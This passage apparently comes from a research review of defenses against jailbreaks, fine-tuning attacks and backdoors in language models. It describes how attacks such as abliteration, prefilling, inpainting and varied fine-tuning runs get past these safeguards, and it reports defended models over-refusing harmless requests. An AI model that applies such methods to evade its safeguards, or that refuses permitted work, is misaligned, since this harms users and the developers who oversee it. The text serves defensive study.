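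$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

On Llama-3-8B, untargeted LAT gave similar or slightly weaker protection than targeted LAT against most attacks, but much weaker protection against GCG and prefilling.

### One training step

For jailbreaks, each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. One step of targeted LAT goes as follows:

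1. Run the request through the model and take the activations at four layers spread through the network.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find changes that make the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. Each layer has its own limit on the Euclidean length of the change, and only activations belonging to the request may change.
3. Keep those changes in place and compute a loss that is low when the refusal is likely and the harmful answer unlikely.
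4. Add a second loss, computed without any changes to activations, that keeps the model's behavior on ordinary conversations intact.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the total.

If *P*(*c*) is the probability of the refusal and *P*(*r*) that of the harmful answer, both under the changed activations, the losses in the second and third steps are

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r) - \log(1 - P(c))$$

$$L_{\text{defense}} = -\log P(c) - \log(1 - P(r))$$

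Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.9 and gives the harmful answer with probability 0.05. The attack loss is 3.0 + 2.3 = 5.3. The search might then find a change that lowers the probability of refusal to 0.2 and raises that of the harmful answer to 0.7, which reduces the attack loss to 0.6. The defense loss is then 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8. If the weight update raises the probability of refusal to 0.6 and lowers that of the harmful answer to 0.3 under the same change, the defense loss falls to 0.9. The next step is to search for a new change against the updated weights.

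### Jailbreaks and computing cost

Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with refusal training and with adversarial training on embeddings. On Llama-3-8B, attack success rates in percent were:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (a gradient search over tokens) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
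| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model still complied with 99.8% of a set of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones.

Unlike the Llama-3 experiment, the Llama-2-7B experiment separates the effect of LAT from that of the embedding attacks. Training with the embedding attacks but without LAT cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding LAT gave the best robustness on average, but there was little room left for improvement.

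LAT's clearest advantage was that it needed less computation. R2D2, the HarmBench team's adversarial training on GCG inputs, needed 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training. The version with LAT needed only nine times as much as plain refusal training and did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. The difference in hours of processor time was smaller, at about 36-fold.

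GCG's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 19.7% under StrongREJECT, the judge used for the table, and 59.6% under HarmBench's judge, though the methods compared similarly under both. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that even StrongREJECT sometimes counted too many successes. Testing by hand, they also found that some innocent-sounding questions still got harmful answers from the defended Llama-3.

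All six tests attacked the model through the text it reads or continues. None attacked the activations, so the results don't show how well the model resists the kind of attack it was trained on. Mądry's group had reported that kind of result for image classifiers.

### Backdoors and unlearning

The backdoor experiment used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the bad behavior looked like but trained without the trigger. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, with and without LAT. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With the trigger present, one model's score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. DPO with LAT worked much better than DPO alone on all five models,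 with little loss of general ability.

In the unlearning experiments, LAT was added to RMU, a method that pushes activations for hazardous text toward a random direction. On the cybersecurity questions of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, the original model scored 43.2%, RMU reduced this to 28.4%, and RMU with LAT reduced it to 24.4%. A brief fine-tuning attack with two examples then raised the score to 35.0% for RMU and 31.0% for RMU with LAT. Across the unlearning experiments on WMDP, LAT reduced the share of lost performance that such attacks recovered from 74.7% to 59.9%.

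### What a ball of activation changes covers

An input affects a model's later layers only through the activations it produces, so a model that behaved well for all possible activations would also behave well for all inputs, including jailbreaks that nobody has thought of. Casper and colleagues describe attacks on activations as a relaxation of attacks on inputs, since they also include states that no real input can produce. They suggest that latent adversarial training might therefore support stronger assurances of robustness.

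But LAT trains only on activations within a distance *ε* of those that a known request produces, so the argument holds only for harmful inputs whose activations fall within that distance.

If an input shifts each of the 4,096 numbers in one of Llama-3-8B's activation vectors by the same amount, the Euclidean distance is that amount times √4,096, or 64. Suppose that training covers a radius of 5 around a known harmful request. The shifts here are invented for illustration:

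| New input | Shift in each number | Distance | Inside the ball? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same request, slightly reworded | 0.05 | 3.2 | Yes |
| A harmless question on the same subject | 0.10 | 6.4 | No |
| The same request, disguised as a coding exercise | 0.20 | 12.8 | No |

Training protects against the reworded request if the search found the worst change and the weights adapted to it. It gives no such protection against the disguised request, however good the search was. A radius of 13 would include the disguised request, but it would also include the harmless question, which the model might then learn to refuse. Real attacks also often add text, and *δ* covers only the token positions of the original request.

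Adversarial training on images has a similar limit, since accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply once the changes were larger than those used in training. But the threat model for images included the ball of allowed changes, so an attacker who left it was breaking the agreed rules. In LAT, the ball is the defender's guess about where harmful inputs will land, and someone who writes a prompt does not have to stay inside it.

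Kumari and colleagues could base their guess at the perturbation size on measurements, because they had a supply of adversarial images. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several sizes and kept the one that worked best, but this doesn't measure how far real jailbreaks move the activations. They also call a round ball "arguably unnatural", because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The same radius can go far beyond normal activations in one direction and stop short of them in another. In an experiment on unlearning the Harry Potter books, they tried a ball stretched to fit the activations, which preserved more general ability but removed less knowledge.

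### Natural prompts that got through

Few researchers have set out to retest LAT. Most of the outside evidence comes from papers that propose another defense and use LAT for comparison, so their writers had little reason to tune LAT well or design an attack for it. Low attack success rates in these tests are therefore only weak evidence that LAT is robust, though high rates are strong evidence that it is not.

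Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviors. After latent adversarial training, GCG succeeded 9% of the time, PAIR 15% and plain requests 1%. An attack that tries many random alterations of a request succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 99% on the original model and 56% against circuit breakers.

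A fifth attack, called inpainting, succeeded 94% of the time against LAT, nearly as often as against the original model (98%). It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write natural prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. It needs no gradients from the target model and doesn't use any knowledge of how LAT works.

Hu and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two sources of error. A defender may fail to find the worst change near a training example, or the training examples may cover too little of the language people use. LAT addresses the first problem. In their account, a request in the past tense or in another language falls under the second, because it is an ordinary input of a kind the training examples didn't include.

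Their experiments also suggest that allowing larger perturbations during training would not be enough. They removed the distance limit from adversarial training on embeddings, so that only the number of search steps limited the training attack. Inpainting still succeeded 88% of the time. The training search starts at a known request and follows the gradient toward a fixed answer, so it explores only a small part of the allowed region.

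Their own method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), adds starting points by using the diffusion model to write 16 prompts for each harmful behavior, then searches for embedding changes around each one. Inpainting's success rate on Llama-3 fell to 32%, and an attacker who could choose the best of all five attacks succeeded on 36% of behaviors, compared with 94% against LAT. Training on the generated prompts without the embedding search left the model open to random alterations, which succeeded 88% of the time. However, DAT trains on prompts from the same kind of generator that inpainting uses, which makes its improvement against that attack less impressive.

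LAT also made the model less helpful. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, Llama-3's score fell from 66.0% to 44.4% with LAT and to 46.4% with DAT. Sheshadri's test of harmless requests had shown almost no loss of helpfulness. As with circuit breakers, the loss was greater when the harmless requests were closer to forbidden subjects.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, reported results more favorable to LAT on a different set of attacks, mostly fixed templates and automatic rewrites. LAT made three of the four models safer than their own method did. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but LAT reduced the model's usefulness much more. Human attackers, who can adapt as they go, have also broken LAT models.

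### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

Earlier research had found that a chat model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations. Someone with white-box access can estimate this direction by comparing average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Removing it from the activations makes the model much less likely to refuse.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions and so make this harder. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat with untargeted LAT at its fourth layer and, for comparison, with adversarial training on embeddings. They then measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests lay along each direction:

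| Model | First direction | Second direction | Refusals after removal of the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding attacks | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

After LAT, two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference, compared with 54% in the original model. Of the directions Abbas and colleagues tested, the one taken from the LAT model was also the most effective against all three models. They conclude that LAT gives the model a cleaner representation of refusal, which an attacker can isolate more easily.

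The evidence that LAT made the model more vulnerable to this attack than the original is weaker. The two refusal rates differ by only 18 requests out of 520, and their confidence intervals overlap. The advantage of training on embeddings is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance. The study covers only one older model and the untargeted method, so the targeted version might behave differently. Casper's team had explicitly excluded this kind of attacker, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the access the attack requires, so the threat is realistic for such models.

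### Newer variants

Two later defenses, ReFAT and Deep-Refusal, train the model to refuse even when the refusal direction is removed from its activations. Deep-Refusal removes it at randomly chosen layers and token positions. Both avoid the computation a search would require, but neither explores many of the ways a model might fail.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main weakness of existing latent adversarial training (LAT) methods is the narrow range of harmful responses they train against. Targeted LAT always aims for a prewritten harmful answer, and removing the refusal direction tends to produce plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also lead to role-play, code and answers in other languages.

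Their version needs no harmful answers. In each round, it learns 64 changes to an early layer whose effects on a later layer are large and different from one another. It does this by maximizing the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a matrix *C*, whose columns are the average shifts that the changes cause at the later layer. Two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.4 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles, so maximizing the norm favors shifts in different directions. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all 64 changes.

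Chen and colleagues did the training for each method themselves and compared the methods on three models. The table shows how harmful Llama-3-8B's answers were on average under two attacks, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often it refused OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The CodeChameleon attack disguises requests as programming tasks.

| Training | GCG | CodeChameleon | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
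| None | 29.8 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| ReFAT | 5.7 | 18.7 | 29.9% |
| Deep-Refusal | 4.0 | 19.1 | 32.3% |
| DAT | 3.3 | 19.0 | 27.4% |
| Target-free LAT | 2.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |

The four older methods cut the harm from GCG by at least 80% but barely affected CodeChameleon, and the pattern was similar on the other two models. One would expect this if disguised requests produce activations far from those used in training. Targeted LAT also nearly quadrupled refusals of harmless prompts.

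Target-free LAT did much better against CodeChameleon. An experiment on another model supports the explanation that variety matters, since training on the 64 most dissimilar changes worked as well as training on all 512. The new method still doubled Llama-3's over-refusal, even though its training data included other prompts from OR-Bench. None of the seven attacks in the comparison targeted the new method's assumptions, so it has not yet been tested against an adaptive attack. Chen and colleagues expect their method to be limited because it still adds changes to the activations of known requests, and so explores only the area around them.

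## Tamper-resistant training and how it fared in later tests

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training are meant to protect a model whose weights haven't been changed. A company that runs its own model can also screen requests, filter answers and close accounts, but these measures don't work for an open-weight model, because attackers run copies on their own machines and the developer can't recall them. A few steps of fine-tuning usually remove ordinary refusal training, and circuit breakers don't prevent this. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested five fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B. After these attacks, jailbreaks succeeded on average 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model and 84.8% against a version with circuit breakers.

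Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a safeguard in place after someone else has trained the model further. Most of the work concerns dangerous knowledge, and researchers usually compare the model's scores on the WMDP questions before and after an attack.

### RMU and RepNoise

Li's group published RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) alongside WMDP. RMU pushes a model's activations for hazardous text in a random direction, so the later layers receive noise instead of usable information about the subject.

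RepNoise (representation noising), from a 2024 paper led by Domenic Rosati, pushes the activations for harmful questions and answers toward random noise at every layer. Its developers wanted to remove information that an attacker could recover by fine-tuning. They reported that a defended Llama-2 still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that fine-tuning at a higher learning rate could break the defense.

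Neither method simulates an attacker during training. TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa's team introduced, does.

### How TAR works

TAR starts by scrambling the model's representations of hazardous text. It assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model so that its activations for that token in hazardous text align with that vector. This step alone reduced Llama-3's score on the biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised the score to 61.6% on average.

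The second stage is adversarial training in which the attack changes the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated these steps 750 times:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, test the copy on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not use, and penalize it for predicting the next token confidently.
3. Test the unattacked model on harmless text, and penalize poor predictions and any drift in its activations.
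4. Adjust the original weights to lower the weighted sum of these penalties, and discard the copy.

If *θ* stands for the weights and attack(*θ*) for the weights after a simulated attack, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Computing the exact gradient would require differentiating through all 64 steps of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treated the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights, so they could compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original ones. Athalye's group had used a similar shortcut to attack image defenses that had shattered gradients.

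For dangerous knowledge, the tamper-resistance loss is the negative of the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$L_{\text{TR}} = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If there are only four possible tokens, a model's entropy is 0.17 when it gives one token a 97% probability and the others 1% each, and 1.39, the maximum, when it gives each 25%. Minimizing the loss raises entropy on hazardous text, which trains the model to keep assigning nearly equal probabilities to the possible tokens even after an attack.

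An earlier method tried to raise the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested it, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss was low in later steps. When they used entropy as the objective instead, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the 64 steps.

### The original claim

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR withstood tests against 28 attackers using up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They assumed that an attacker could change the weights freely but would not spend a large fraction of the computation needed to train a model from scratch. In the first version of the paper, the average biosecurity score after the attacks was 31.3% with TAR and 57.7% with RMU.

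A revised version has these figures, averaged over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for the other subjects:

| Subject | No defense | RMU, before attacks | RMU, after | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

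TAR lowered accuracy on MMLU questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals, and jailbreaks still succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues added some of the attacks to the test after finding that they broke earlier versions of TAR. One such attack had raised the biosecurity score to 58.7%. After the team included a shorter form of it in training, the score under that attack was 29.7%. They presented this as evidence that developers can patch TAR's weaknesses, but it also suggests that protection depended on the simulated attacks resembling the real one. They also reported that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common and cheap technique that trains only a small set of weights.

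### Running the same attacks again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) retested TAR and RepNoise within each defense's threat model, using the models their developers had released. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, had helped break many of the image defenses.

Qi and colleagues first repeated three of the attacks originally used to test TAR, with the original code. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Qi's team ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the order of the training examples. The results varied widely, and the original figures fell within the range. But for all three attacks, the most successful of the five runs raised the score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

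If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose that an attack works in 30% of runs. A tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing the defense hold. An attacker who runs it five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of at least one success:

| Chance of success per run | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
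|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |

The attacker can keep the best model, so an average over runs understates the danger. If two runs leave the score at 25% and a third raises it to 65%, the average is 38%, which makes the defense look partly successful.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and found one cause, a software library that had been replacing their chosen random seeds with a default one. As a result, the tests presented the data only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used in training, and so measured resistance to familiar attacks more than anyone had realized. After they corrected the error, TAR held up consistently for 500 steps, but results varied at 1,000. Attacks in the revised evaluation use 500 steps by default, so its averages don't show that TAR resists attacks lasting thousands of steps.

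RepNoise had a similar problem. The original code never shuffled the training examples, so every run was identical. When Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times, the most successful runs at two of the three learning rates (which set the size of each training step) made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Replacing the original training program with a widely used one made the attacks even more reliable.

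Qi and colleagues also criticized how TAR's results were averaged. Of the 28 attackers, 20 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning that largely broke the defense. If 26 attacks left the score at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 28%, even though either of those two attacks would recover most of the knowledge.

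### Exploding gradients

Some of the original attacks did fail often. To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss during fine-tuning and saw a large spike in the first few steps, where the gradients were extremely large. They suspected that these gradients changed the weights so drastically that the attack wrecked the model before it could recover the knowledge.

To test this, they designed an attack that started with smaller steps. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack recovered most of the biosecurity score in every run. This supports their suspicion that TAR's protection depends on instability at the start of fine-tuning. Tamirisa's team had seen a similar failure with the earlier loss and had tried to avoid it.

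TAR's exploding gradients closely resemble gradient masking in image classifiers. In both cases, the attacker's search fails because the gradients are unusable, even though the weights or inputs the attacker wants still exist nearby. Fixing the search works in both cases. A better search also defeated the network that Mądry's group had trained on one-step attacks.

TAR's gradient problems differ from those of image defenses such as Defense-GAN, which add a long chain of computations that makes gradients with respect to the input explode or vanish. In TAR, the affected gradients are with respect to the weights, and the problem results from training. An oversized step can also damage the model the attacker is trying to use, whereas an image attacker can discard a failed image and start again from the original. The instability therefore hinders careless attackers, but not those who understand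 it.

### Knowledge that was still there

TAR and RepNoise hid the abilities they were meant to remove. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR-defended model only on the biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, and its score on the biosecurity questions largely recovered. If TAR had removed the hazardous knowledge, an attacker would have had to supply it again. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

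The first TAR model did not hide hazardous knowledge well even without fine-tuning. It scored above 45% on the WMDP questions when Qi and colleagues put them in Llama-3's ordinary chat format and read the full answers. The standard test had used only the probabilities of the letters A to D at the first position of the answer, where this model often wrote something else.

Tamirisa's team traced this weakness to their training data. The text meant to preserve harmless abilities had included a lot of biology, so the training had partly protected the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. They removed that material and released a second model, which no longer scored higher in the chat format. Qi and colleagues used this second model in the repeated attacks.

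The second model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Qi and colleagues measured this by asking 100 basic biology questions and using GPT-2, a small language model, to compute the perplexity of the answers, which is higher when text is harder to predict. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the original Llama-3, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second.

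Other abilities suffered even more:

| Test | Llama-3-8B | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| HEx-PHI (compliance with harmful requests) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

Tamirisa's team had measured how much this version of TAR harmed the model's abilities mainly with MMLU, which requires only a choice among four answers. The score fell by about ten points, which gave little sign that the model had almost lost the ability to work through mathematics problems. TAR had also weakened Llama-3's ordinary refusals, so the model complied more often with harmful requests of kinds that TAR did not target.

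### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

An attacker may not need to train a model to make it do something it can already do. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) on TAR and on SEAM, a 2025 defense by Wang, Zhu and Wang that causes harmful fine-tuning to damage the model.

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions. If *g_h* and *g_b* are these gradients, a small harmful training step of size *η* changes the loss on harmless text by about

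$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$$

When the gradients point the same way, the attacker's training step lowers both losses. When they are opposed, their dot product is negative and the step raises the loss on harmless text, so the attacker gets a more compliant but less capable model. This protection has no effect if the attacker never takes a training step.

Kuo and colleagues used prefilling and abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from the model's weights. The figures below are attack success rates, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks of harmful requests.

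| Benchmark | Defense | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
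| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration on two of the three benchmarks. TAR did better, and Kuo and colleagues suggest that simulating an attack during training suppresses harmful behavior more strongly than SEAM's objective. They also found that TAR's activations separated harmful and harmless requests more clearly.

TAR's advantage is uncertain, however. Another table in the same paper lists abliteration's success rate against TAR on HarmBench as 77% instead of 33%, without explanation. In a later experiment on BeaverTails, with a different judge and different requests, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 99% against the undefended model. TAR also reduced the MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, and a less capable model may give fewer answers that a judge considers harmful.

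The abliteration figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. This is a fair measure of the worst case, since an attacker can try them all, and a small selection did almost as well against SEAM. For TAR, Kuo and colleagues trained the refusal version and simulated shorter attacks than Tamirisa's team had. That version had given only modest protection in the original tests. Their TAR results are therefore better evidence about the general approach than about the released biosecurity models.

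Their proposed fix, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates abliteration during training and penalizes the edited model for producing harmful text. On a small Gemma model, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% when used alone and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. ART alone also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone did not make fine-tuning attacks less successful. Combining it with TAR lowered their success rate to 43%, the lowest of any defense tested, but abliteration still succeeded 67% of the time. Kuo and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for ART, so its resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown.

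### Slowing the attacker down

Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make all further training impractically slow. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, analyzed it mathematically. They first retested older defenses, including RepNoise, which Rosati had helped develop. They fine-tuned each model at several learning rates and counted the steps until its biosecurity score passed 60%:

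| Defense on Llama-3.1-8B | Lowest learning rate | Next lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| RMU | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 |

A tester who used only the lowest rate would conclude that all three defenses worked. At the highest rate, the attacker needed 66 steps against TAR, more than six times as many as against the undefended model, but that is still very little work.

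Training speed depends on how sharply the loss curves. If it curves sharply in one direction, a large step overshoots and makes the model worse, so the attacker has to take tiny steps in every direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 10,000 and another, which the attacker cares about, a curvature of 1. A step size of 0.0001 is safe in the first direction, but in the second it closes only 0.01% of the remaining gap at each step, so it takes about 6,900 steps to close half of it.

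Rosati and colleagues' method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), creates such steep directions without changing what the model computes. For example, a model that multiplies its input first by 1 and then by 2 gives the same output if those weights become 10,000 and 0.0002. But adding 0.01 to the second weight, which would originally have changed the product from 2 to 2.01, now changes it to 102. SpecDef does this to a few of a model's weight matrices by multiplying their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input, and adding a layer that cancels the effect.

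The method took less than 15 seconds to apply to a model with 20 billion parameters and had almost no effect on the model's abilities. In the biosecurity test on Llama-3.1-8B, with a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning ruined the model at every learning rate tried. Three optimizers designed for uneven curvature did not overcome the defense at high multipliers.

However, an attacker who knows about SpecDef can undo it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the simplest way is to merge each altered matrix with the layer that cancels it. They also proved a more general result, which applies even when the defender disguises the change. If the largest singular value in any layer is *M*, an attacker can spread the stretching over *k* layers and reduce it to

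$$M^{1/k}$$

A multiplier of 10,000 spread over four layers becomes 10 in each. If the defender squares it to 100 million, the attacker needs eight layers to keep it at 10 in each. The attacker's work therefore grows only in proportion to the number of added layers, however large the multiplier. Under the theorem's assumptions, this applies to every method that slows training by increasing curvature without limit. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can prevent accidental or casual misuse but can't stop a capable attacker.

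Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, reached a similar conclusion about locks that rearrange weights without changing the model's outputs. They also argued against using training to find a lock that resists training, because the defender has to rely on the same gradients that the lock is supposed to make useless. In a small experiment on MNIST, they tried 29 strengths of a penalty meant to make a network hard to fine-tune, at three learning rates. No run produced a locked network that still worked, although they could construct one by hand. The argument may help explain why TAR balances protection and ability poorly, since it also uses gradient descent to look for weights from which gradient descent will fail.

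Their own method, DLR-Lock, instead makes training resource-intensive. It replaces certain blocks of the model with much deeper, narrower ones that compute nearly the same function. Running the model requires storing only the current layer's activations, but training requires storing every layer's, so the added depth greatly increases the memory needed for training. Sakamoto and colleagues tested several adaptive attacks, including one that converts the new blocks back into ordinary ones, and none made fine-tuning efficient again, though these are the developers' own tests. The lock also increases the resources harmless users need, and since it preserves what the model can do, it offers no obvious protection against attacks that need no training.

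### Leaving the knowledge out

The retests of TAR and RepNoise suggest that fine-tuning works so quickly because it restores knowledge the model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from ever acquiring that knowledge by filtering the text used in pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text.

The filter used a list of terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. It kept training documents that contained fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90% of the total. The strong version of the filter removed all the rest. A weaker version, used only in the last part of training, passed the rest to a small classifier that judged whether their content was hazardous. Filtering with both the term list and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

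O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did poorly on biosecurity questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the best defenses added after training withstood. The researchers compared them with circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training, but not with TAR, which they considered too expensive and delicate to use.

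This is stronger evidence than TAR had, because the attacker has to teach the model something new. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train these models, so the result doesn't show how they would fare against an attacker who trained on much more data. The unfiltered model was also weak, because the team stopped training it at a score of about 50% on the biosecurity questions to save computation. Filtering requires training a model from scratch, so it can't protect one that already exists.

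The main limitation is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breakers helped because they could disrupt this use. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with circuit breakers, but none of their defenses withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the missing information.

Rosati and colleagues also tested a filtered model. At one learning rate it reached only 47.6% on the biosecurity questions after 510 steps, but at a higher rate it passed 60% after 126 steps. Those 126 steps are more than any of the older defenses in their comparison needed at the higher rate, though far fewer than the 10,000 in the original evaluation. The two teams used different attacks, and the filtered model already scored 40.8% at the start of Rosati's test, so the step counts are not directly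 comparable. Toolkits such as TamperBench address this problem by running the same attacks on every defense.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether missing knowledge is enough to predict resistance. Its experiments rearranged the weights of O'Brien's filtered and unfiltered models without changing their outputs, then applied the same short fine-tuning attack. One rearrangement raised the filtered model's score after the attack by 8.7 percentage points, and another lowered the unfiltered model's by 17.3 points. The arrangement of the weights therefore affects how quickly a model learns, even when its knowledge is the same. The attack used plain gradient descent, and the differences might be smaller with a better optimizer. The paper also gives a mathematical construction of a completely filtered model that learns the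 missing material in a single step.

Filtering also requires developers to choose which documents to exclude before training starts. *DETER* (2026) points out that the remaining text can still teach the hazardous subject, and that a stricter filter removes more of the material the model needs for useful abilities. It proposes keeping the documents and interrupting pretraining at regular intervals to train against the hazardous ones, so that the model learns its other abilities while this training suppresses the hazardous knowledge.

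## Studies that tested several defenses with the same attackers

Most of the retests described so far examined one defense at a time, so it is hard to tell whether their results differ because of the defenses or because of the attacks, judges and models. Three larger studies each tested several defenses. The attackers had access only to a chat window in one study, mainly to a model's outputs in another, and to the weights in the third.

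### People with a chat window

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people try to get past four defenses through conversation. Most of these people had already tested at least three leading models before the models were released. The study came from Scale AI, which sells such testing, and its first author, Nathaniel Li, had also led the work on WMDP.

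All four defenses used Llama-3-8B. They were circuit breakers, Cygnet, LAT and DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even when it is already partway through a harmful answer. The testers worked through 240 HarmBench behaviors as follows:

1. One person tried for up to 30 minutes to get the harmful answer.
2. If they got only part of it, a second person started again without seeing the first attempt.
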